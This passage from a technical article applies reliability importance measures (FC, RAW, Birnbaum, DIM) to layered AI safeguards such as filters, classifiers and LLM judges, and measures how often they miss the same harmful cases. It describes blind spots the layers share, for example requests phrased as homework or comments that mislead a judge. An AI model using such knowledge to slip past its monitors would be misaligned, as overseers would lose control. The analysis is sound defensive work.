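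H overtakes F on FC, the measure used to choose which layer to improve, once about 2.6% of harmful requests avoid F. F keeps the highest RAW, the measure used to choose which layer to guard, until the share reaches about 16%. An operator who doesn't know whether the share is 1% or 5% therefore doesn't know which layer to improve first, but can be fairly confident about which to guard. A rough count of how harmful requests arrive may help the operator more than a precise test of F.

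Extending the existing F, with its 10% miss rate, to uploaded files would cut the leak rate by 64%, back to 2.4%. This is a larger cut than making F perfect in its present position (29%) or halving the reviewers' error rate (about 40%). The operator can't read it from any layer's FC, because extending F changes the structure of the tree, so the operator has to redraw the tree and recalculate Q.

### Fussell-Vesely importance

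Reactor software often reports Fussell-Vesely importance next to FC, and many analysts use the two names interchangeably, but the measures differ. Fussell-Vesely importance is the probability that at least one cut set containing the component occurs, divided by the total risk. FC includes only the part of the risk that a perfect component would remove.

Bäckström and colleagues explain the difference with an example in which any two of three events cause the failure. An AI equivalent is a panel of three judges that blocks an agent's action if at least two of them object. A harmful action gets through if judges 1 and 2 miss it, or 2 and 3, or 1 and 3. Suppose each judge misses 20% of harmful actions, independently of the others. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, 96 are missed by exactly two judges and 8 by all three, so 104 get through.

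Judge 1 missed 72 of those 104 together with at least one other judge, which gives a Fussell-Vesely importance of 72 / 104, or 0.69. But 8 of the 72 would have got through even if judge 1 had objected, because the other two judges both missed them. A perfect judge 1 would prevent the other 64, so its FC is 64 / 104, or 0.62.

Bäckström and colleagues recommend FC for setting priorities because it has a definite meaning, the share of the risk that perfecting the component would remove. It also extends easily to groups of components and to events whose probabilities depend on one another. They regard Fussell-Vesely importance as an approximation to FC that is useful when speed matters or for comparison with older results. The two coincide under the rare-event approximation, which adds up the cut sets' probabilities and ignores their overlap, so the choice between them hardly matters for components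 that rarely fail. If each judge missed only 1%, the gap would be about a third of a percentage point. Safety layers for AI miss far more often, and in the chatbot, C has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.21 and an FC of 0.17.

The names of these measures are unreliable, so an operator should check the formula. Laitonen and Niemelä use "Fussell-Vesely importance" for a p / Q, which is the formula for FC. Bäckström and colleagues say that the RiskSpectrum program will label FC "FC/FV" and the older measure "FVH", where the H stands for "historical". An operator can easily find out which measure a program calculates by running the three-judge panel through it.

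The rare-event approximation can also distort RAW. Borgonovo (2006), in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*, points out that standard software often sets a component's failure probability to 1 inside a formula that holds only for small probabilities, and shows that the resulting probability can exceed 1. For the chatbot, adding the two cut sets gives a leak rate of 2.5%, close to the true 2.4%. Setting C's miss rate to 1 in that sum gives 12%, which is impossible because only 10% of harmful requests get past F. The approximation gives C a RAW of 4.8 and H a RAW of 4.2, so C appears more important, although their true RAWs are equal. An operator can avoid this error by calculating RAW exactly, which is practical for a stack of a few layers.

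### The case for Birnbaum importance

Laitonen and Niemelä would replace FC and RAW with the failure probability and Birnbaum importance. They object that the usual pair is redundant, since anyone who knows a component's failure probability and FC can calculate its RAW. They also object that FC and RAW are both ratios to the present risk, so a component's values can change sharply even when the component itself has not changed.

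They illustrate the second objection with a pump, a valve and a pipeline, where failure of any one stops the flow. The pump fails 1% of the time and the pipeline once in 100,000. The pipeline's FC is about 0.001 and its RAW about 99. The designers then add a second, more reliable pump and a second valve in parallel, and the system's failure probability falls from about 1% to about 0.002%. The pipeline's failure probability and Birnbaum importance are unchanged, but its FC is now 0.47 and its RAW about 47,000, so someone who looked only at those two figures might think that the pipeline had become dangerous.

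The same thing happens when the chatbot's operator halves F's miss rate to 5%. F's RAW doubles from 10 to 20, although losing F would still let through 24% of harmful requests. F's Birnbaum importance stays at 0.24. The Birnbaum importance of C and H halves, which is correct because their failures now do half as much damage. Their FC and RAW don't change, because the total leak rate has halved too.

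This is a good argument for recording miss rates and Birnbaum importance whenever an operator compares two versions of a stack, but a less convincing one for ranking layers by Birnbaum importance alone. The main criticism, reported by Borgonovo, is that the measure ignores how often the component itself fails. Borgonovo also shows that ranking by it amounts to assuming that every failure probability changes by the same absolute amount. For the chatbot, that means taking one percentage point off each miss rate. Going from 20% to 19% might take the reviewers an afternoon of training, whereas to go from 5% to 4%, C has to catch a fifth of the answers it now misses.

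In a stack where every layer can block, this assumption always favours the layer that is already best. Multiplying Birnbaum importance by the miss rate corrects for this and gives 0.024 for F, 0.019 for H and 0.004 for C. Each product is the amount of leakage that making that layer perfect would remove, so the products rank the layers in the same order as FC. For a single decision about one version of the stack, FC and RAW are easier to explain and lose no information that matters.

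### Changes to several layers at once

An operator often changes more than one layer at a time. For example, C and the reviewers might both work from the same written policy, so a clearer policy would improve both. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned that a group of components can matter even if none of them matters individually. The operator can't measure a group's importance by adding its members' FC values. The values for F and H add up to 1.79, and no improvement can remove 179% of the leaks.

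Borgonovo and Apostolakis (2001), in *A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making*, introduced the differential importance measure (DIM) for this purpose. Suppose that every layer's miss rate changes by a small amount. A layer's DIM is the share of the resulting change in the leak rate that comes from that layer:

DIM of layer i = (a_i × change in p_i) / (sum of a_j × change in p_j over all layers)

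DIM ranks the layers as Birnbaum importance does if every miss rate changes by the same small number of percentage points, and as FC does if every miss rate changes by the same small proportion.

| Layer | DIM, equal changes in percentage points | DIM, equal proportional changes |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| H | 0.23 | 0.40 |

The values in each column sum to 1, apart from rounding. The DIM of any group is the sum of its members' DIMs, so the operator can rank every combination of layers without recalculating the tree. For example, if a clearer policy would cut the miss rates of C and H by a tenth and a new version of F would do the same for F, then C and H together account for 49% of the total gain and F for 51%, so the two projects are worth about the same. Additivity also helps when a layer has a different miss rate on each route and so appears several times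 in the tree. Borgonovo proves that such a layer's DIM is the sum of the DIMs of its entries.

DIM works only for small changes. The straight-line formula predicts that cutting both C's and H's miss rates by a tenth would remove 9.6% of the leaks, which matches the exact figure. But if the operator halved all three miss rates, the formula would predict a 98% reduction in leaks, while the true reduction is 74%.

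To find the RAW for losing several layers completely, the operator has to recalculate the leak rate with all of them failing. If C and H both fail, 10% of harmful requests get through, the same as when either fails alone, so the pair's RAW is still 4.2. If F and C both fail, every harmful request gets through and the pair's RAW is about 42. An operator that buys F and C from the same vendor could lose both to one bad update, and neither layer's own RAW measures that risk.

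## Measuring how often layers miss the same cases

The chatbot's FC and RAW values were calculated by assuming that its layers fail independently. An operator can check this assumption by running every layer on the same harmful cases and counting how often two or more layers miss the same case. The operator can also calculate RAW directly from these counts, without assuming independence.

### Running every layer on the same cases

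The logs of a working deployment can't supply these counts, so the operator has to run a test with blocking switched off, so that every layer judges every case. The chatbot's operator would record whether the input filter (F) would block each harmful request, then have the model answer it either way so that the output classifier (C) can judge the answer. The human reviewers (H) would read every answer without knowing what F or C had decided.

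The operator can then work out what would have happened to each request if a layer had been broken or perfect. Here are four invented rows from such a log:

| Request | F | C | H | Leaks now | Leaks if F always misses | Leaks if C never misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | catch | catch | stop | no | no | no |
| 2 | catch | miss | stop | no | yes | no |
| 3 | miss | catch | clear | yes | yes | yes |
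| 4 | miss | miss | stop | yes | yes | no |

Two requests leak now. If F always missed, three would leak, so F's RAW in this small log is 1.5. If C never missed, one would leak, so C's FC is 50%. To calculate that FC, the operator needs the reviewers' verdict on request 4, which C would not have sent them in practice. The method works for any arrangement of layers because the operator only has to apply the stack's logic to each row.

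To measure a joint miss rate, testers have to run all the layers on identical inputs. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) explains the problem with attacking each defence separately, using prompts tuned to beat it, and recording which harmful goals succeed. Two defences could both fail on the same goal but on different prompts, and each might have caught the prompt that beat the other. Even a test on identical inputs is only approximate if one layer rewrites the prompt, because in deployment the next layer receives the rewritten version.

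The test cases should not contain hints. In Yang's study of layers that check an agent's actions, each action came with a human-written description, and 126 of the 560 descriptions of harmful actions contained a giveaway word. Yang hid the descriptions from the judges. An extra judge from DeepSeek missed 5 cases on one test set without the descriptions and none with them.

The log should record each layer's original verdict, not just "caught" or "missed", so that the operator can later count a referral to a human as either one. It should also record refusals to judge separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model to grade whether attacks had succeeded, and it declined to grade 240 of 8,003 responses. A second grader found that 167 of the 240 were successful attacks. When they sent the first grader the same prompt twice, its verdicts on whether the attack had succeeded differed 4.7%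 of the time, so they graded each response five times and took the majority verdict.

### Recording which model answered

The model that answers a test case may not be the one the operator requested. Anthropic offers a setting that reruns a refused request on another model within the same call, and the response includes the name of the model that answered. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute, records that name for each answer, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Claude's own apps make this switch by default and that the conversation then stays on the less capable model. A tester who put many cases into one conversation could therefore get every verdict after the switch from the wrong model. Safety tests are especially prone to this because harmful cases are the most likely to be refused.

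A substitution can also happen without a visible refusal. Of the 50 batches that Claude Opus 4.8 answered in place of Opus 5 in Yang's study, 12 followed a refusal and 36 showed the change only in the field that names the model. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the harmful actions in one test set but only 32% in another, so an operator comparing those sets would partly be comparing two models. Yang draws no conclusion about the cause.

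### The joint miss rate and phi

The two judges in Yang's study that each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions were Claude Haiku 4.5 and the partly substituted Opus judge. Their counts, under the lenient rule for referrals, were:

| | Opus caught | Opus missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku caught | 471 | 30 | 501 |
| Haiku missed | 30 | 29 | 59 |
| Total | 501 | 59 | 560 |

Independence predicts about 59 × 59 / 560 = 6.2 joint misses, but there were 29, or 5.2%.

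Phi expresses this overlap as a correlation. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both layers miss exactly the same cases. For two layers with miss rates p and q,

phi = (joint miss rate − p q) / √(p (1 − p) q (1 − q)).

The two judges have a phi of 0.43. Rearranging the formula gives the joint miss rate:

joint miss rate = p q + phi × √(p (1 − p) q (1 − q)).

When layers are accurate, even a small phi can make joint misses much more common than they would be if the layers failed independently. If two layers each miss 10% of cases and phi is 0.1, the joint miss rate is 1.9%, nearly twice the 1% expected under independence. If they each miss 1% and phi is still 0.1, the joint miss rate is 0.11%, about eleven times the expected 0.01%.

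Phi can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. If p is the smaller rate, the highest possible phi is

√(p (1 − q) / (q (1 − p))).

The GPT-5.5 judge missed 8 harmful actions under the lenient rule, and the Haiku judge missed 6 of those 8. Phi is only 0.25 despite this large overlap. Haiku missed 59 actions in all, so at least 51 of its misses could not be shared, and the highest possible phi for this pair is 0.35. An operator should therefore report phi together with its upper limit.

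### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang also expresses the overlap as a number of layers. This is the number of independent layers, each with the stack's average miss rate g, that would leak as much as the real stack does:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g).

g is the geometric average, so for two layers it is √(p q). For the Haiku and Opus judges, the result is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or 1.32, which means that together they are equivalent to about one and a third independent layers.

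The lowest possible value, which Yang calls the floor, is ln(lowest miss rate) / ln(g). A stack reaches it when all the other layers miss every case that the best layer misses. The floor is 1 if the miss rates are equal and higher if they differ. On Yang's cloud and deployment test set, where the rule layer misses about half the harmful actions, the floors for the rule layer with each judge range from 1.54 to 1.73 when referrals count as misses. A score of 1.75 there would look close to the score for two independent layers but would barely exceed the score for complete overlap.

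### What Yang measured

Yang's three test sets contain 1,119 agent actions. Of these, 560 are harmful and should be blocked, 379 are harmless, and 180 deserve only a warning and are in neither group. The five layers are the rule layer and four judges: GPT-5.5, Haiku, Opus and Claude Sonnet 5. No attacker adapted to the layers, so the results describe these fixed cases and don't measure protection against someone who studies the stack.

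The table gives the results for all ten pairs under the lenient rule.

| Pair | Misses of each | Both missed | Expected if independent | Phi (highest possible) | Equivalent layers (floor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, Opus | 59, 59 | 29 | 6.2 | 0.43 (1.00) | 1.32 (1.00) |
| Haiku, Sonnet | 59, 95 | 43 | 10.0 | 0.51 (0.76) | 1.28 (1.12) |
| Opus, Sonnet | 59, 95 | 49 | 10.0 | 0.60 (0.76) | 1.21 (1.12) |
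| GPT-5.5, Haiku | 8, 59 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.25 (0.35) | 1.40 (1.31) |
| GPT-5.5, Opus | 8, 59 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.25 (0.35) | 1.40 (1.31) |
| GPT-5.5, Sonnet | 8, 95 | 5 | 1.4 | 0.15 (0.27) | 1.57 (1.41) |
| Rules, GPT-5.5 | 75, 8 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.04 (0.31) | 1.80 (1.36) |
| Rules, Haiku | 75, 59 | 9 | 7.9 | 0.02 (0.87) | 1.94 (1.06) |
| Rules, Opus | 75, 59 | 7 | 7.9 | −0.02 (0.87) | 2.06 (1.06) |
| Rules, Sonnet | 75, 95 | 10 | 12.7 | −0.04 (0.87) | 2.13 (1.06) |

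Every pair of judges missed several times as many actions together as they would have if their misses were independent. When the rule layer was paired with each judge, the number of shared misses was close to what independence would give. Under the strict rule, a pair of judges is equivalent to 1.22 to 1.44 independent layers, and the rule layer with a judge is equivalent to 1.86 to 2.09.

Adding more judges helped much less than it would have if their misses were independent. Under the strict rule, multiplying the four judges' miss rates gives an expected 0.16 leaks among the 560 actions, but 19 got past all four. Together, the four judges gave as much protection as 1.65 independent layers.

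The pattern held in several repetitions. Yang reran the three Claude judges with the exact version fixed on every call, and under the strict rule the judge pairs were worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers and the rule pairs 1.88 to 2.18. The judges' miss rates changed far more between runs than these values did. The DeepSeek judge, from a third vendor, overlapped with the other judges about as much as they overlapped with one another.

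Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found similar overlap in other tasks. They measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges and calculated that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. That figure measures how much a panel's votes are worth as evidence, so it differs from Yang's count of how often every judge misses. They found even stronger dependence among accurate frontier judges, including judges from different providers.

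Yang tested only general chat models as judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of judge, and found that errors were correlated between the two kinds as well. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. But the comparison covered only two decision models, and the task was grading work against a rubric, so the findings may not carry over to judging harmful actions.

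### Calculating RAW by switching a layer off

In a two-layer stack where either layer can block, a layer's RAW is the number of cases the other layer misses divided by the number both miss. The Opus judge alone misses 59 harmful actions. Adding the Haiku judge reduces this to 29, so removing Haiku would double the misses, giving it a RAW of 59 / 29, or 2.0. If the two judges' misses were independent, it would be 9.5. Pairing Opus with the rule layer instead leaves only 7 misses, so the rule layer's RAW is 8.4, slightly more than the 7.5 expected under independence.

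FC would not reveal this difference, because it is 1 for every layer in such a stack, however much the misses overlap.

The same calculation with Yang's counts shows what each possible partner adds to the Opus judge. Opus alone misses 59 actions under the lenient rule and 61 under the strict rule.

| Layer added to Opus | Leaks, lenient | RAW, lenient (if independent) | Leaks, strict | RAW, strict (if independent) |
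|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 7 | 8.4 (7.5) | 7 | 8.7 (7.2) |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 9.8 (70) | 27 | 2.3 (10) |
| Haiku | 29 | 2.0 (9.5) | 35 | 1.7 (7.4) |
| Sonnet | 49 | 1.2 (5.9) | 53 | 1.2 (5.2) |

The GPT-5.5 judge refers so many harmful actions to a human that it ranks first under the lenient rule but well behind the rule layer under the strict rule. With fallible reviewers, its RAW lies between the values in the two columns.

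With all four judges in the stack, there are 19 strict leaks. One of the Claude judges can be removed without adding any, while removing any one of the other three raises the total to 22, 25 or 32. The RAW values are therefore 1.0, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.7, but they would be between 5 and 10 if the judges failed independently.

Yang lists five conclusions that the treatment of referrals changed:

| Result | Lenient | Strict |
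|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of the GPT-5.5 judge | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Phi between GPT-5.5 and the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Harmful actions GPT-5.5 catches after the three Claude judges miss them | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers, GPT-5.5 with a Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge did significantly better than two judges, on one test set | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

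Yang describes all five changes as reversals, although some are only changes of degree. In each case, the lenient rule made the GPT-5.5 judge look better. An operator who reports results under only one rule should therefore choose that rule before looking at the ranking.

### An improvement that adds no coverage

A layer can become more accurate without making the stack safer. In Yang's study, a pack of cloud-security rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but added no coverage to the stack. On the cloud test set, the pack caught 17 more harmful actions under the lenient rule, but all four judges had already caught every one.

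On that test set, the pack reduced the rule layer's misses from 46 to 29, but the rule layer and the Sonnet judge both still missed the same 3 actions, so the pair's leak rate did not change. The rule layer's RAW in that pair stayed the same, because the number of leaks without it did not change either. The Sonnet judge's RAW fell from 46 / 3, about 15, to 29 / 3, about 10, so the better rules made the operator less dependent on the judge.

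Before adopting such an improvement, the operator can run the proposed version on the cases that currently get through. If it catches none of them, it is useful only as a backup for another layer. Yang warns against concluding that extra rules never help, since the result comes from one pack and almost entirely from one test set.

### Exact intervals for small counts

When joint misses are rare, a few cases can change RAW a great deal. An exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval shows how much. For 7 joint misses in 560 cases, the 95% interval for the joint miss rate runs from 0.5% to 2.6%. If the true rate were at the lower limit, the chance of seeing 7 or more joint misses would be 2.5%, and if it were at the upper limit, the chance of seeing 7 or fewer would be 2.5%.

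RAW is 1 divided by the share of the Opus judge's misses that the rule layer also missed, which is 7 out of 59. The operator should calculate an interval for that share and derive the interval for RAW from it. The table does this for several of Yang's counts.

| Count | 95% interval for the share | RAW | 95% interval for RAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules missed 7 of Opus's 59 misses | 4.9% to 23% | 8.4 | 4.4 to 20 |
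| Haiku missed 29 of Opus's 59 misses | 36% to 62% | 2.0 | 1.6 to 2.8 |
| Rules missed 2 of the 19 actions that all four judges missed (strict) | 1.3% to 33% | 9.5 | 3.0 to 77 |

The intervals for the rule layer and the Haiku judge beside Opus do not overlap, so their order is fairly certain even though the rule layer's exact RAW is not. Haiku's interval is also far below the 9.5 that independence predicts. In the full stack of five layers, the rule layer's RAW could be from 3 to 77, so the figure of 9.5 alone is not a sound basis for a decision.

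The main way to reduce this uncertainty is to test more harmful cases. At a joint miss rate of 1.25%, an operator would need about 2,400 harmful cases to observe 30 joint misses. The interval around a RAW of 8.4 would then run from roughly 6 to 12. This assumes that the cases are independent. An operator learns much less from fifty variants of one attack than from fifty different attacks, so the exact interval understates the uncertainty when the test set contains many such variants.

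### When no case gets past both layers

If no test case gets past both layers, the calculated RAW is infinite, but this does not show that the layers never miss the same case. Similarly, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that seeing no harm in a drug trial does not show that the drug causes none, and recommends asking how many patients took part and how carefully the researchers looked for harm.

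When an event occurs zero times in n cases, the upper 95% limit on its rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 / n when n is above 30. Zero joint misses in 560 cases would therefore be compatible with a joint miss rate of up to 0.5%. If the rule layer had caught all 59 cases that the Opus judge missed, the upper limit on the share of the judge's misses that the rule layer also misses would be 5%, and the rule layer's RAW would be at least 20.

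In Yang's first test set of 129 harmful actions, the rule layer missed 8, and each judge caught all 8. A judge's RAW beside the rule layer is therefore 8 / 0. But missing none of 8 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 31% on such cases, so the data support only a RAW of at least 3.2. A judge that missed 10% of cases independently of the rule layer would miss fewer than one of the 8 on average, so this result is weak evidence that the two layers complement each other.

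Bootstrapping does not solve the problem, because it estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed cases. If those cases include no joint misses, neither will any of the samples. Möller and Ahrenfeldt (2021) make this point about medical trials in *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events*. They prefer one-sided limits and recommend inverting a ratio when its denominator is zero. An operator can do the same with RAW by reporting the leak rate with the layer divided by the leak rate without it. In this example, that ratio is 0, with an upper limit of 0.31.

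### Why independence remains unproven

A phi near zero does not show that the rule layer and the judges are independent. Yang tested for independence with the odds ratio, which compares the odds that one layer misses a case when the other has missed it with the odds when the other has caught it. An odds ratio of 1 means independence, and Yang decided in advance to accept anything between 0.5 and 2 as close enough to it. No pairing of the rule layer with a judge passed. For the rule layer and the Opus judge, the 90% interval ran from 0.37 to 1.79. With these two layers' miss rates, an odds ratio of 1.79 would mean about 12 joint misses and a RAW of 4.9 for the rule layer. For the rule layer and the GPT-5.5 judge, which shared only two misses, the interval ran from 0.31 to 10.

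All four rule pairs passed an easier test, which required phi to lie between −0.30 and 0.30. But the GPT-5.5 and Sonnet judges also passed, although Sonnet missed 5 of the 8 cases that GPT-5.5 missed. The two judges' miss rates are so unequal that their phi cannot exceed 0.27, so too much overlap could not have made them fail the test. Yang had planned this check and rejected the test because of the result.

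The choice of test cases may also favour the rules. Yang's project produced both the rule layer and all three test sets. It tuned the rules on the first set, and when a case in the second exposed a missing rule, it added the rule and kept the case. These two sets supply 473 of the 560 harmful actions. The added rules barely changed the overlap in the second set, where the earlier rules gave nearly the same number of equivalent layers. But the rule layer does far worse on the cloud set, where its miss rate of 52.9% would give it a RAW of 1.9 even if its misses were independent. An operator whose agents mostly manage cloud services should not expect the RAW of 8.4 from the pooled data.

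Yang also ran the rules and the three Claude judges on 558 risky shell-command snippets from RedCode-Exec, a test set by another team. The rules missed 431 snippets and the judges missed between 336 and 407, counting referrals as misses. On a scale where 0 is complete overlap and 1 is independence, the rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, and pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rules still overlapped less with the judges than the judges did with one another, but the rules and judges were no longer close to independent.

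## How training data, shared models and hard cases make layers fail together

Joint-miss counts show how often two layers miss the same case but not why, and the right remedy depends on the cause. Buying the second classifier from another vendor may help if both layers use the same language model, but it won't help if both apply the same written policy and that policy has a gap. An operator can check for four causes: overlapping training data or labels, a common base model or teacher, a shared written policy, and cases that are hard for any detector.

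### What layers can have in common

Suppose the chatbot's input filter (F) and output classifier (C) learned from the same labelled examples, and the annotators marked questions about growing a pathogen as harmless whenever they looked like homework. Both layers learn the same exception, so F passes a request written as homework and C passes the answer. Similarly, neither layer learns to recognise an attack that is missing from the examples. If the operator later uses human reviewers' decisions as labels, the reviewers' errors can spread in the same way.

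Developers often build a classifier by further training a general language model, called the base model. If F and C have the same base model and that model can't read a particular cipher, both layers will probably miss requests written in it. A teacher, meaning a model whose verdicts serve as training labels for other models, can pass on its mistakes even to models with a different base. Two safeguards inside one model can also overlap. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, cite the example of unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Researchers had proposed it as a complement to refusal training, but later work found that the two function similarly.

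Layers can fail together even if all they share is a written policy. If the policy allows teaching material on microbiology, F, C and the human reviewers (H) might all pass a detailed protocol because it is written as a lesson. All three would be following the policy, so training them to follow it more closely wouldn't help.

Some cases are hard to detect no matter who builds the detector. Someone planning an attack might ask what temperature keeps a bacterial culture alive. The question reads exactly like one from a student or a cheesemaker, so any layer that sees only the text will often let it through.

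To tell these causes apart, the operator can change one thing at a time and count the joint misses again.

| Suspected cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping data or labels | Retrain one layer on separately collected and labelled examples, with the same base model and policy | Fewer joint misses at a similar miss rate |
| Common base model or teacher | Rebuild one layer on an unrelated base model, or without the teacher's labels, and keep the rest the same | Fewer joint misses at a similar miss rate |
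| One written policy | Ask experts to label cases by the harm they could do, without showing them the policy | Harmful cases that every layer passes because the policy allows them |
| Hard cases | Group the cases by how often other layers miss them, then compare joint misses with the independent prediction inside each group | Little excess overlap inside the groups |

The third test requires new labels because a test set labelled according to the policy would count these cases as harmless. The fourth is difficult to interpret because the layers used to measure difficulty may have been trained on the same data as the pair under test, in which case a shared blind spot would look like a hard case. Yang's estimate of how much of the judges' overlap was due to difficulty ranged from 31.8% to 61.8%, depending on how difficulty was measured and how referrals were counted.

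### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Software engineers studied shared failures long before anyone layered AI classifiers. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority result. The method's expected reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. From one specification, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random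 tests and checked the results against a 28th program that had already been through several million.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed on two of those tests. Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 tests.

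They found 45 faults, and about half involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can be arranged in two ways. This mistake made one program fail on 231 tests and another on 37, and the first program failed on all 37 of those tests.

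Programmers at both universities made some of the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson doubted that the specification caused them, since an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Testing may also catch each programmer's individual slips but leave the misconceptions they share. The same could happen with AI layers if every vendor tests against the same public collection of attacks and fixes what it finds. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in debugging, which makes each version more reliable but may make the versions more alike.

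The experiment used one small program, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs and did not mean that N-version programming never works. Some of the method's supporters still objected. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the pair accused them of inaccuracies. The experiment is good evidence that separate development doesn't guarantee independent failures, but it doesn't show how much the failures of AI layers overlap.

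Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and people have started experimenting with N-version programming again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). If one model writes all the versions, they also share an author, which the students' programs did not.

### Why separately built layers still share misses

Hard cases alone are enough to make independently developed layers fail together, as Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved for computer programs. The proof is short. Imagine all the layers that developers might have built for a task, and let m(x) be the share of them that would miss case x. Now pick two of these layers at random, without letting the choice of one affect the choice of the other. The chance that both miss case x is m(x) × m(x). The joint miss rate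 is the average of this over all cases:

joint miss rate = mean of m².

The variance of m is the mean of m² minus the square of the mean of m. Rearranging gives

joint miss rate = (mean of m)² + variance of m.

The squared mean is the usual prediction for independent layers, and the variance is the error in that prediction. The error is zero only if every case that can occur is equally hard. Layers with low miss rates can still be dependent, because their dependence comes from how much difficulty varies from case to case.

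Suppose that layers miss 90% of harmful cases with a probability of 5% and the other 10% with a probability of 55%. The mean miss rate is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%.

Independence would therefore give a joint miss rate of 1%. The actual rate is

0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 0.0325, or 3.25%.

The two layers both miss 3.25% of cases, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. The difference of 2.25 percentage points is the variance of the miss probability across cases, and 93% of the joint misses come from the hardest tenth of cases. If either layer can block, each layer's risk achievement worth (RAW) is 10 / 3.25, or about 3.1, instead of the 10 it would be with independent misses. Phi, the correlation between the layers' misses, is 0.25 even though the layers have no data, model or policy in common. A positive phi is therefore not enough to show that two layers share a component.

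The same assumptions show what happens when the operator adds more layers.

| Layers | Leak rate if any layer can block | If independent | Leak rate if a majority must object | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 0.1% | 6.4% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.001% | 6.0% | 0.9% |
| 7 | 0.15% | 0.00001% | 6.1% | 0.3% |

If any single layer can block, extra layers always help, but much less than they would if the layers failed independently. If a majority must object, seven layers do slightly worse than five. More than half of all possible layers miss each hard case, so a larger panel is more likely to outvote the layers that catch it. As the panel grows, the leak rate rises back to 10%. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in some of their examples, where an intermediate number of versions worked best.

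They also analyzed very reliable programs that fail 2 times in 10,000 on average. If the versions failed independently, a majority vote among five of them would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. With the variation in difficulty that they considered reasonable, reaching that rate would take seventeen versions.

Their formula averages over all the pairs that developers might have built, and a particular pair can overlap more or less than that average. An operator should measure the overlap between its own layers where it can. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when software must almost never fail. Most AI layers miss often enough for an operator to observe their overlap, but the same problem arises in stacks with very low leak rates.

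### Layers that find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee draw all the layers from one population, so the same cases are hard for every layer. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to versions built by deliberately different methods. Let a(x) be the chance that a layer of one design misses case x, and b(x) the chance for a layer of the other design. Then

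joint miss rate = mean of a × mean of b + covariance of a and b.

The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both designs. It is negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than two independent layers would.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose each design still misses 55% of the hard cases, which make up a tenth of the total, and 5% of the rest.

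| How the hard cases of the two designs relate | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| The same tenth is hard for both | 3.25% |
| The two hard tenths are unrelated | 1% |
| The two hard tenths never overlap | 0.75% |

Most of the gain comes from avoiding a shared hard tenth of cases. Ensuring that the two designs have no hard cases in common reduces the joint miss rate further, but only from 1% to 0.75%. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood concludes from a model of redundant hardware that forced diversity can theoretically do better than independence.

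In an AI stack, a text-matching rule and a language-model judge could be such a pair. The rule misses a dangerous command that its authors never listed, but the judge may recognise it from context. A comment saying that the command is part of a routine test may mislead the judge, but it has no effect on a rule that matches only the command. The failures of Yang's rule layer and a judge were much closer to independent than the failures of two judges, even when the judges came from different vendors.

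### Correlated errors across language models

An operator who wants variety will often buy layers from different vendors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how much vendors' models differ. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer.

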